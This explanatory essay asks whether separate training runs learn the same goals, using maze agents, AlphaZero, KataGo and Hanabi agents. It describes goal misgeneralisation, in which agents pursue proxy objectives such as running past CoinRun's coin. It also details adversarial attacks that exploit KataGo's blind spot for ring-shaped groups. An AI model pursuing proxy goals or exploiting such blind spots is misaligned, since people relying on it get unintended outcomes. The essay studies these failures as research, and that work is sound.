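Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Sampling error can't explain this, because the standard error of a preference over 1,000 test mazes is less than two percentage points. Other agents were odd in other ways. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines had a single pure colour, and it clearly preferred purple lines. Agent-56 and Agent-3824 did not prefer the white line they had trained on to a yellow one, as if the blue grid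 had no effect on them. Agent-2505 had no colour preference and was competent in every test.

The figure of 1 in 512 describes only one particular oddity. The researchers' list of outliers names ten of the 512 agents, including one with slightly circular colour preferences that they attributed to statistical noise. They had 22 measurements for each agent and looked for anything strange, so they were likely to find something. Still, Agent-439 came from the same training procedure as the others and was just as good at reaching objects. A developer who had trained only a few agents would very probably not have known that such an outcome was possible.

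### Why an uneven environment produces agreement

The same experiments also help explain why runs sometimes agree. With textured backgrounds, agents trained from most seeds preferred the gem to the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek examined the textures and found that their colours were spread unevenly across the three grids. If a background is already bright in the red grid, for instance, a yellow line stands out less there and is easier to find in the green grid, so most runs will come to depend on the green grid, whatever their seed. The researchers think this is why the red and green lines gave such different results. The difference disappeared with grey backgrounds and was much smaller with black ones.

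If two grids are equally useful and each run settles on one by chance, two reruns will match about half the time. If the background textures make one grid 95% likely to be chosen, two reruns will match about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). Nobody had chosen the textures to influence the agent's goal, and they were unrelated to what it was rewarded for. An accidental feature of the environment can therefore make separate runs agree, and changing that feature can undo the agreement.

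CoinRun is probably a more extreme case of the same thing. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals that are simpler than the intended one or give more frequent feedback. An agent can make progress to the right at almost every step, whereas the coin is a small object that matters once per level. Moving right is so much easier to learn than getting the coin that the seed has little effect on which goal the agent learns.

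Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, give a more exact account of why simple goals come first. They trained agents on an open 11 × 11 grid with cheese that was often in the top left corner. The agents tended to go through the same stages during training. An agent first moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Later it still headed for the top left but took the cheese if it was on the way, and finally it went directly to the cheese.

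Their theory describes an idealised learner that weighs a policy's regret G, which is how far its score falls below the best possible, against its complexity λ. Take a simple policy with regret G₁ and complexity λ₁, and a better but more complex one with G₂ and λ₂. The learner favours the simple policy until it has seen about n* episodes, where

n* / log n* = (λ₂ − λ₁) / (G₁ − G₂).

If the cheese is rarely away from the corner, an agent that always goes to the corner loses little reward, so G₁ − G₂ is small and n* is large. Runs that end before that point will all have the same simple goal. The formula applies to the idealised learner, and its exact relation to ordinary training is still an open problem. In the experiments, though, complexity rose sharply as agents moved from one stage to the next, and the estimated complexity of the first stage was fairly consistent over 25 seeds (28.4 ±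 5.7).

Because the environment has so much influence, a pattern found in one maze may not hold in another. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents in 8 × 8 mazes to reach objects such as a red cross or a blue ring, then offered them pairs of other objects. Shape guided their choices more than colour did, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues had found. This was clearest in agents trained on black objects, which generalized by shape. The maze walls were also black, so colour did little to distinguish those objects.

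Brown and Young could predict most of these choices from an agent's training history. Their model, which used the same 57 fitted parameters for all the agents, correctly predicted the preferred object in 79% to 88% of the clear-cut pairs, depending on how they treated episodes in which the agent reached neither object. They trained only one agent for each history, so the experiment doesn't measure how much reruns differ. But the model would have been very unlikely to predict this well if the random seed had mattered more than the history.

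They also trained many of the agents on one object and then on another. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still had a strong preference for blue things and diamonds, compared with one trained only on the cross. When the two objects shared a colour or shape, swapping the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. A successor retrained from an existing model may therefore keep some of that model's goals because of its earlier training, which a successor trained from scratch would not have.

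### Small worlds and shallow goals

All of these environments are tiny, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that theirs may be too simple for an agent to learn any meaningful generalization. They expect a more complex agent to show real preferences for colour or shape.

It is also debatable whether their agents differ in their goals or only in what they can see. An agent that depends on the green grid cannot detect the red line on a black background, so it is hardly choosing between two objects when it goes to the gem. Shah and colleagues count a system as capable of a task if a little further training would let it do the task well. Agents that overlook the red line might meet that standard, and their behaviour would then still count as pursuing a different goal, but the experiments did not include the extra training. An AI that could recognise both objects and still went for one of them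 would be better evidence that retraining can produce different goals.

In the maze experiments, the random seed controlled both the agent's initial weights and the mazes it trained on. The hundred BERT models, by contrast, all learned from the same examples, in different orders. The split between red and green could come from the initial weights, the mazes or both. Training one group of agents on identical mazes with different initial weights, and another on different mazes with identical weights, would separate the two influences. Each agent would take about 40 minutes of computing to train.

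## Chess and Go programs: shared strategies and a shared blind spot

Nothing in the mazes penalised an agent for relying on one colour grid instead of another. Chess and Go programs train against an opponent, so a bad habit can lose them the game. This is the main reason to expect separate training runs to agree in these games. They mostly do, but strong Go programs share a serious error that this kind of training failed to remove.

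### Learning from self-play

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without seeing any human games. It combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a board position and gives a probability for each possible move (the policy) and an estimate of who will win (the value). Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview with the developer of the open-source Go program KataGo, explains how such a program improves. The search follows the network's suggested moves several moves ahead, uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions, and settles on better moves than the network's first guesses. The program plays many games against itself this way, and training then adjusts the network so that its policy predicts the moves the search chose and its value predicts who won. The improved network makes the next round of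 search stronger.

In self-play training, the only reward is the result of the game. Each run starts from random weights and generates its own games, so two runs with different seeds learn from different data, unlike McCoy's BERT models, which were all trained on the same data. If two runs still agree, the game itself is the most likely cause.

### Why competition should produce agreement

Chess and Go are zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A strategy is a plan that gives a move for every position the player could face. In principle, a table could list every strategy for each player and the result of every pairing. Here is a tiny example showing the row player's payoffs. The column player's payoffs are the negatives of these.

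| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | −1 | −2 | 3 |

The row player can guarantee at least 0 by choosing A or B, but risks losing 2 by choosing C. The column player can hold the row player to at most 0 by choosing X or Y, but risks losing 3 by choosing Z. Both guarantees are 0, so the value of this game is 0.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that they always meet in a finite two-player zero-sum game, provided that the players may choose among their strategies at random. This is the minimax theorem. If M is the table of payoffs, p gives the row player's probabilities and q the column player's, then

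max over p of min over q of pᵀMq = min over q of max over p of pᵀMq = v.

The number v is the value, and a strategy is optimal if it guarantees its player that result. Rock-paper-scissors has a value of 0, which a player can guarantee only by choosing at random, with each option equally likely. Chess and Go players don't need to randomise because they can see the whole board. Perfect play from the opening position therefore has a fixed result, but that result is hard to compute. Wu believes that the largest Go board anyone has fully solved is 5 × 5 or perhaps 5 × 6, while the standard board is 19 × 19.

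A game can have several optimal strategies, but they are interchangeable. Suppose p and p′ are both optimal for the row player, and q and q′ for the column player. Playing p guarantees the row player at least v, even against q′. Playing q′ holds the row player to at most v, even against p. When p meets q′ the result must therefore be exactly v, and the same reasoning covers every other pairing. Two training runs that both reached perfect play might choose different moves, but neither would do any worse for meeting the other. (Optimal strategies in cooperative games, such as the card game Hanabi, need not have this property.)

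In the table, strategy C earns 3 against Z, the best result available, so a program that faced only Z would learn C. It would start losing as soon as its opponents switched to X or Y. In self-play the opponent improves along with the program, which should expose the weakness of strategies like C and eliminate them. But A and B differ only against Z, so once opponents stop playing Z, training does not favor either, and two runs could settle on different ones.

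This argument covers only optimal strategies, and no existing chess or Go program is known to play optimally on a full board. Exploitability, the usual measure of this shortfall, is how much the best possible opponent could gain beyond the value of the game. A program can beat every human and still be highly exploitable if nobody has found its weaknesses.

### Cycles and the spinning top

Self-play can also fail to settle on one strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays rock will learn to play paper against its copy, then scissors, then rock again. If chess worked like this, two training runs could stop at different points in the cycle and produce strategies with little in common.

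Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, studied how much of this circularity real games contain. They write f(πᵢ, πⱼ) for the result when strategy πᵢ plays strategy πⱼ. Strategy πᵢ wins if this number is positive, and swapping the two strategies flips its sign, so f(πᵢ, πⱼ) = −f(πⱼ, πᵢ). A list of strategies forms a cycle if each one beats the one before it and the first beats the last.

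"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that ordinary games contain long cycles of strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. The proof treats early moves as a code. If each player can send the other n bits of information while both a win and a loss are still possible, then about 2ⁿ strategies can identify themselves to one another and then win or lose on purpose in any pattern, including one long cycle. Tic-tac-toe has room for 5.58 bits, enough for 47 such strategies. Go has room for at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies.

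Strategies that lose on purpose are weak, and a program training to win soon stops using them. Czarnecki and colleagues therefore proposed that a game's strategies are arranged like a spinning top, where height is general strength and width is how much the strategies at that level beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. The top is widest among fairly weak strategies and narrows towards the strongest, where results depend mostly on skill and little on which style counters which. The researchers found this shape in all nine games they examined.

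If the picture is right, two half-trained programs could play in very different styles, and the styles of two excellent ones could not differ as much. The proof establishes only that the long cycles exist. The evidence that strategies vary less near the top level of skill comes from the experiments, which can sample only a tiny share of the possible strategies in a large game.

### Four AlphaZero runs and one opening

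McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, provide a more direct comparison of training runs. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion, was one of the team. They first looked at how AlphaZero values the pieces. Beginners learn that a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook about five and a queen about nine. AlphaZero never received these numbers, so the researchers estimated its own from its value output, using the formula

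v̂ = tanh(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₅d₅ + b),

where d₁ to d₅ are one side's advantage in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The weights w₁ to w₅ show how much each kind of piece matters to the network. They approached the conventional values after about 128,000 of the million training steps.

That result appears to come from a single run, so it shows agreement between AlphaZero and human players, not between reruns. McGrath and colleagues also compared two runs. They tested whether a simple formula could detect chess concepts, such as whether a player can capture the opposing queen, from the network's internal activity. They repeated the test at many stages of training in both runs, and the concepts developed in much the same way.

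AlphaZero learned chess openings by a different route from human players. The earliest recorded human games nearly all begin by moving the king's pawn two squares, and other first moves became popular over the following centuries. AlphaZero started with all 20 legal first moves about equally likely and gradually discarded the bad ones. The entropy of its preferences, a measure of their spread, fell from 4.32 bits to 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits in three runs with different seeds. The final values are equivalent to choosing evenly among about seven or eight moves, although some of the remaining spread comes from randomness that training adds to the games. Human players and AlphaZero still came to favour many of the same openings, so the order of discovery seems to have mattered fairly little.

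The runs differed sharply in how they answered the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening in which White's third move brings a bishop out to attack a knight. Black can reply by developing the other knight (3...Nf6, the Berlin defence) or by challenging the bishop with a pawn (3...a6). McGrath and colleagues recorded the probability the policy assigned to each reply after a million training steps, before any search.

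| Training run | 3...Nf6 | 3...a6 | 3...Bc5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 0.7% |
| Seed 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Seed 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Seed 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% |

Two runs settled on the knight move and two on the pawn move. All four gave the bishop move hardly any probability. McGrath and colleagues did not find the split surprising, because in chess theory there is no major difference between the two main replies. The runs agree where the choice affects the result of the game but can differ where the options are about equally good. Zhao and colleagues' language models showed the same pattern with answer formats and grammar rules.

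It is less obvious why each run committed so heavily to one reply instead of dividing its probability between them. The search rule probably contributes. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, give the rule that AlphaZero uses to decide which move to examine next. It picks the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + C × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)),

where Q(a) is the move's average result so far, P(a) the policy's probability for it, N(a) the number of times the search has tried it, N the total for the position and C a factor that controls exploration. If two moves have equal Q, the search tries them roughly in proportion to P. Training then adjusts the policy to match how often the search tried each move, which reproduces the preference it already had. Nothing pushes the two moves back to equal shares, so a small early lead can persist or grow.

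Two replies that produce equally good results can still lead to very different games. The Berlin defence often leads to an early exchange of queens and a long technical endgame, so a spectator who likes attacking chess would care which reply a program had learned. AlphaZero's reward did not reflect such preferences.

Chess programs can play at a high level in different styles. Zahavy and colleagues trained a group of AlphaZero players with an extra reward for reaching different positions from one another. The players castled on different sides, built different pawn structures and specialised in different openings. The best of them was 30 Elo points stronger than ordinary AlphaZero, enough to score about 54% against it. Choosing the most suitable player for each opening raised the advantage to 50 points, or about 57%. Because these players shared one network and were rewarded for differing,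 the experiment doesn't show how much ordinary training reruns would differ.

### The circular groups that Go programs misjudge

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid. Touching stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. A group with two separate enclosed spaces, called eyes, is normally safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once. Much of the skill in Go is judging which groups will survive.

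*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an adversary, a program trained to find weaknesses in KataGo. The adversary played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its training took about 14% as much computing as KataGo's. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human player. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move.

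The adversary plays Go badly, but it wins by getting KataGo to build a large group of stones that forms a ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe, although the adversary can capture it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

Why a ring causes this mistake is still partly conjecture. In a comment under *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a post about how another program, Leela Zero, works, Wu suggests that the network passes a partial count of eyes from stone to stone. The count comes out right in an ordinary group, but in a ring it could travel round more than once and include the same eye several times. Groups with two or more eyes almost always survive in the training games, so an inflated count would make the network very confident that the group will survive. In the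 Go Magic interview, he says more generally that rules of thumb for recognising real eyes work for ordinary groups but fail for loops, which are rare in training. People also find these shapes confusing at first, but they usually understand them after a few examples.

Amateur players beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. Wang and colleagues present this rock-paper-scissors cycle, which includes a program far stronger than any human, as evidence against the claim that Go becomes steadily less circular as skill increases. The cycle may instead mean that KataGo is further from optimal play than its results suggested. Czarnecki and colleagues expect cycles to shrink near optimal play, and KataGo is not close to optimal, since it loses to a poor player that relies on one trick.

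The weakness is so large that a person can exploit it without a computer's help. A Go expert on Wang's team learned the method from the adversary's games and beat a KataGo-based program even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. By contrast, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, needed a two-stone head start when he beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026. 강 (2026) reported the match in the Korean press in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. Shin seems to have won through ordinary good play.

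### A shared error and a low transfer rate

Other teams trained Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo with the same general method as KataGo but different code and self-play games. Wang and colleagues tested their adversary on both without training it further. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

Those figures suggest that Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo share the weakness to some extent, because the adversary loses to amateurs and should win almost no games against a superhuman program without it. The adversary was also at a disadvantage in these games. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies, and Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo often replied differently. The figures could therefore make the weakness look more specific to KataGo than it is.

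A human attacker can adjust to such differences. *Human games*, a collection of game records on the project's website, shows that the same expert, Kellin Pelrine, won six of nine games against Leela Zero when it searched 4,096 positions per move. Wang and colleagues report that other people have beaten ELF OpenGo, Sai and the Chinese program FineArt with the attack. In his comment on the Leela Zero post, Wu says he found the same misjudgement in all four independently trained programs he tested.

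The programs therefore make the same mistake about rings, but they play differently in the moves leading up to one. The Ruy Lopez runs similarly chose different moves but had much of the underlying chess in common. An attack that depends on KataGo's habits will often fail against another program before a ring forms, so a low transfer rate can greatly understate how many programs have the weakness.

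Even versions of KataGo from different stages of the same training run differ in which adversaries can beat them. An adversary that beat the latest network also did well against a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a much earlier one. Adversaries that had learned to beat that much earlier version did poorly against the later ones.

### Self-play or architecture?

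All of these programs used convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points on the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn to judge groups by a local method that fails when a group is very large. If so, the shared architecture would explain why the programs all make the same error.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program learned only from games against itself, so it couldn't have picked up the error from a convolutional network's games. The researchers estimated that it reached the level of top human players when searching 32,768 positions per move, and it won two of three games against professionals.

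The transformer program had the same weakness, misjudging rings of stones on boards as small as 11 × 11. The original adversary, trained against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against it when it searched 512 positions per move, close to the rate against ELF OpenGo. After further training against the transformer, a version of the adversary won 78% of games, even when the transformer searched 65,536 positions per move. A low initial transfer rate therefore reveals little about a program's vulnerability, though the settings of the two tests were not identical.

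This makes convolution an unlikely root cause and self-play a more likely one. In self-play, a program plays against a copy of itself. If it evaluates rings as safe, neither copy will try to capture one, so the mistake doesn't lose games and training doesn't correct it. Similarly, strategy C in the small payoff table looks excellent as long as the column player keeps choosing Z. The argument that opponents expose errors holds only if training includes an opponent that can find them, and a copy with the same blind spot is unlikely to.

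Self-play may not be the whole explanation, because every program in these comparisons was also a deep neural network. Tseng and colleagues leave open the possibility that deep learning more generally causes the error. They suggest trying methods that train against a varied population of opponents, which might discover the attack on their own. If a strong program trained that way didn't make the error, that would be good evidence that self-play is the cause. Architecture also affects how severe the weakness is. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers reduced the attack's success from 70.44% to 23.91% on a set of 24 games with circular patterns.

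The error resembles the CoinRun agents' shared habit of running past the coin. In normal Go games, a rule for judging groups that fails on rings works almost as well as a correct one, and every program examined so far has learned a rule that fails. Since different teams built these programs, a plain rerun of KataGo's original training would very probably produce the error too.

### What extra training changed

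KataGo's developers began adding circular positions to its training in December 2022, starting 0.08% of self-play games from them. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games with KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, by attacking rings in a slightly different way. Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries against later networks. One won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at the same search setting, and another won 56% against the May 2024 version at 65,536 positions per move.

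The researchers also ran nine rounds in which KataGo and an adversary took turns improving against each other. KataGo learned to defeat each adversary it had met, but the last adversary still won 42% of games against the final KataGo when it searched 65,536 positions per move. The researchers then trained another adversary, starting from an early one that did not yet attack rings. It also learned to attack rings, and won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096. Separate searches for a weakness thus kept finding the same kind of position, though the exact shape of the ring varied.

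One adversary that also started from the early version learned a different attack. It made KataGo give away two stones in a situation where a rule against repeating board positions prevents KataGo from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 positions per move. Deeper search weakened it more quickly than it weakened the ring attacks, but the result shows that the ring was not the only blind spot.

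In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of circular positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because rings can combine with other features of a fight in too many ways for added examples to cover them all. KataGo has also adopted transformer networks. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, says in its announcement *Transformers are here* that these networks play significantly better and misread complicated fights less often. Tseng's experiment gives little reason to expect the new architecture to remove the weakness on its own.

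## Hanabi: a fixed objective with incompatible conventions

Chess and Go programs from separate training runs all have the same objective, winning, and they mostly play alike. In cooperative games, a shared objective does not guarantee that agreement. Every run gets the same reward, but a strategy that works perfectly with its training partner can be useless with a partner from another run.

### Ten levers

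Two players who can't communicate each choose one of ten levers. They score one point if they choose the same lever and zero if they don't. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses this game to explain why self-play can fail. In self-play one program controls both players, so it soon settles on a lever and scores 1.0 every time, but another run may settle on a different lever. Cross-play pairs players from different runs. If each run settles on a lever at random, the two players match one time in ten and average 0.1.

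Now suppose that one of the ten levers pays only 0.9. Programs trained by self-play learn to avoid it, because one program controls both players and can earn 1.0 by picking the same other lever for both. But two players from separate runs who each pick one of the other nine levers match only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. They would score 0.9 if both chose the odd lever, which they can identify without any agreement. A program that is better at maximizing its training score avoids that lever more reliably.

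Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem, because the minimax theorem implies that their optimal strategies are interchangeable. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) shows that optimal strategies can fail to be interchangeable even in a simple game where two players each choose a or b and score a point if they match. Always choosing a and always choosing b are both optimal in self-play, but a player using one strategy scores zero with a player using the other.

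### What a hint means

Hanabi is a card game with the same difficulty on a larger scale. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. The team builds a stack in each colour, in ascending order, and scores a point per card, up to 25. Players can see their partners' cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of the team's eight hint tokens to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. Discarding a card restores a token. The team loses one of its three lives for each wrongly played card, and the game ends when none are left.

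Because hints are scarce, good players give them extra meaning. By convention, a hint that a card is green might also mean that the card is safe to play. Many such conventions work equally well, and the rules favour none of them.

Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of several methods, using four network designs and three seeds per design. Agents trained with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the leading reinforcement-learning method for Hanabi, averaged 23.97 points with the partner they had trained with and 2.52 with agents from other runs. One agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but a partner from another run took the hint to mean "play your second card". All 12 agents had the same goal, a high score, but had learned incompatible ways of reaching it.

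The gap depends heavily on the training method. When the researchers added an auxiliary task, predicting whether each card was playable, discardable or unknown, the cross-play score rose to 17.65. The mix of network designs may also have lowered the scores. For a later test, Hu and colleagues downloaded a published self-play agent that scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the seed. They had picked it for its good cross-play, so a typical run would probably have done somewhat worse.

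Changing the seed alone can still ruin cooperation. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) kept the network design fixed and used a standard learning algorithm. With low randomness in training, two-player teams averaged 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play. Five-player teams averaged 24.09 and 0.32. These figures come from only four or five seeds each, but the difference for five-player teams is too big to be due to chance.

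### Other-play: shuffling the colours

The methods that fixed this problem kept the rules and scoring of Hanabi and removed choices that the score left open. The five colours are interchangeable, since swapping red and blue everywhere leaves the game unchanged. Such a relabelling is called a symmetry. Write J(π¹, π²) for the expected score when the first player follows strategy π¹ and the second follows π². Self-play maximizes J(π¹, π²). Other-play, the method that Hu and colleagues introduced, maximizes the average of

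J(π¹, φ(π²))

over all the symmetries φ, where φ(π²) is the second player's strategy with the labels swapped.

The training program shuffles the colours separately and at random for each player in every game. If one player hints red to mean "discard your first card", the partner may see a blue hint and do something else. A convention tied to a particular colour no longer helps them score, but the literal content of a hint is as useful as before. In the lever game, shuffling mixes up the nine equal levers, but players can still identify the 0.9 lever, so agents trained with other-play choose it.

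| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Self-play scores hardly changed, so the colour-specific conventions had added almost nothing to the agents' performance. An agent trained with both additions also did better with people. Twenty members of a board-game club averaged 15.75 points with it and 9.15 with the downloaded self-play agent.

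Shuffling the colours can't remove a convention that treats them all alike. One other-play agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", and it was the worst partner in its group. Other-play also needs a designer who knows the symmetries and an option that stands out. With ten equal levers, the players have an expected score of 0.1 because they have no signal to coordinate on, as *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) observes of a similar card-choosing game.

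Agents trained with other-play still seem to cooperate well when their training code differs. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, wrote 22 versions of the method that differed in details such as the network type and learning-rate schedule. They kept the 11 that learned to play well enough at Yokai, another cooperative game. Agents from different versions averaged 4.85 together, compared with 4.89 for agents from different seeds of the same version. This is encouraging for developers who retrain an AI with slightly different code, although it covers only one game and one method.

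### Off-belief learning: fixing how agents read each other

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) removes arbitrary meanings from hints without using symmetries. The agent assumes that all past moves came from a fixed strategy π₀, usually random play, and that all future moves will come from π₁, the strategy it is learning. A random player's hint that a card is green reveals only that the card is green, so the agent can't read a hidden instruction into it. The agent can still give useful hints because it expects its partner to act sensibly on the facts.

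The new strategy gives action a, after the player has seen history h, the probability

π₁(a | h) = exp(Q(a | h)/T) / Σ_b exp(Q(b | h)/T).

Here Q(a | h) is the expected final score of action a under the two assumptions, and T is a fixed number that controls how strongly the strategy favours the best action. Hu and colleagues proved that this equation has exactly one solution. At the last move of a game, π₀ determines what the player should believe about the hidden cards, so each action has one expected score. Those scores determine the strategy for the last move, which determines the expected scores one move earlier, and so on back to the start. But in ordinary self-play, the meaning of a hint depends on the partner's strategy, which depends on what the hint means, so several combinations of strategy and meaning can be consistent.

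Five runs averaged 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play without any conventions. The researchers then repeated the procedure with the finished strategy as the new π₀. Second-level agents could infer something from a partner's choice of hint, because they now assumed that a sensible player had chosen it. By the fourth level the scores were 24.10 and 23.76. The agents had developed conventions again, and these were nearly the same across runs because each level started from a shared base.

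Off-belief agents also scored higher with a partner that used an unfamiliar convention. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2021) report in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that other-play agents almost always signal by number. If the red 1 and 2 are on the table and the partner draws the red 3, an other-play agent hints "3" to get it played. To produce an agent that signalled by colour, researchers gave extra reward for colour hints early in training. Other-play agents averaged 4.05 with this agent, while fourth-level off-belief agents averaged 21.78. Reruns of other-play had converged on number hints, but a temporary bonus was enough to produce a different convention, so a successor trained with slightly different rewards may not share the convention that the reruns had in common.

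The uniqueness proof requires players to move in turn. It can be applied to the lever game if one player chooses first and the other can't see that choice. With the 0.9 lever included and T close to zero, the second player would assume a random first move and pick at random among the nine better levers. The first player could then do no better than pick one of those nine too. Every run would learn the same strategy, but the players would match only one time in nine.

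### More randomness during training

Forkel and colleagues used a much simpler change to get agents from separate training runs to play well together. Many reinforcement-learning programs include an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for choosing actions more randomly, which helps agents explore. The researchers raised its weight from 0.01 to 0.05 and, after training, had each agent take its most probable action. Two-player cross-play scores rose from 15.45 to 24.45, while self-play scores fell from 24.51 to 24.48. For five players, a weight of 0.08 raised cross-play scores from 0.32 to 21.27.

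A convention can start when one player slightly prefers some meaning for a hint and the partner begins to rely on it. AlphaZero's replies to the Ruy Lopez may have become fixed in a similar way, as small early preferences built up. In Hanabi, a strong bonus keeps evening out these preferences before they can reinforce each other. Forkel and colleagues proved that, with a large enough bonus, an idealised learner reaches the same strategy from any starting point and treats interchangeable options alike. The extension of this proof to ordinary training, which has noisy estimates and finite steps, is still a conjecture.

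The amount of randomness needed varies by game, and sometimes no amount works. In Yokai, an entropy bonus large enough to make agents from different seeds agree left them barely able to play. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports very low cross-play scores in the harder layouts of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, even with a bonus weight of 0.05. That weight may have been too low, since Forkel and colleagues saw cross-play in Overcooked improve at weights up to 0.50. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that when effort lowers an agent's reward, one agent often learns to leave the work to the other. Two such agents from separate runs would get little done together. They also found that a larger entropy bonus does not fix this problem.

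Some environments leave few arbitrary choices. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), driving agents from five training runs did about as well in cross-play as in self-play. Road layouts probably determine many of the choices that Hanabi leaves to convention.

### Language models and the "natural" signal

A small game from the off-belief experiments shows how the problem carries over to language models. Alice sees either a cat or a dog. She can switch on a light to signal to Bob without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game for 1 point. Bob then either guesses the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or declines to guess and gains 0.5. The light earns them 10 points if both know what it means, while removing the wall guarantees them 5 even if they don't. Ten self-play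 runs split between the two possible codes for the light, so cross-play pairs scored 10 about half the time and lost 10 otherwise, whereas off-belief agents removed the wall.

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested current language models on this game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" for the cat and did well when paired with a copy of itself, but it lost when paired with GPT-5.2, because GPT-5.2 took "light on" to mean the dog. In its written reasoning, each model justified its code as the usual or natural one. Greater capability did not reliably help. The small Qwen3-14B usually chose the safe option, while the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking switched on the light whichever animal it saw.

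These models come from different companies, so their disagreement is weak evidence about reruns of one model. In a closer comparison, the researchers asked the same model several times to write a program for both players, then paired programs from separate attempts. Across the study's nine games, these pairs did clearly worse than programs paired with themselves. Some programs put cat before dog and on before off, matching "cat" with "on", while others treated off and on as 0 and 1, matching "cat" with "off". The model's weights stayed the same, so the randomness came from generating the text.

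A shared written rule worked much like other-play. Hayler and colleagues told the models to avoid any signalling convention that an equivalent one could replace, and the models then consistently removed the wall. The rule also made them too cautious in games where partners had time to establish a convention as they played.

Language models have one advantage over agents that learn Hanabi from scratch because they have all been trained on a great deal of human writing. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 models to pick the answer that others would pick. The models often matched or beat people, and models from the same family agreed more with each other. In Hanabi, *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that teams mixing Grok 3 Mini with o4-mini scored between the two models' averages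 of 14.9 and 11.3, so their scores did not collapse as those of SAD agents did. The paper tested only that pairing, and models that score so far below the maximum of 25 may rely less on elaborate conventions.

Shared habits can also make coordination harder. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, had copies of one model play each other without communicating. The copies generally did well when they had to choose the same action. When they had to choose different ones, several open-weight models got close to the worst possible score because both copies tended to make the same choice.

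## Language models: common values, variable character

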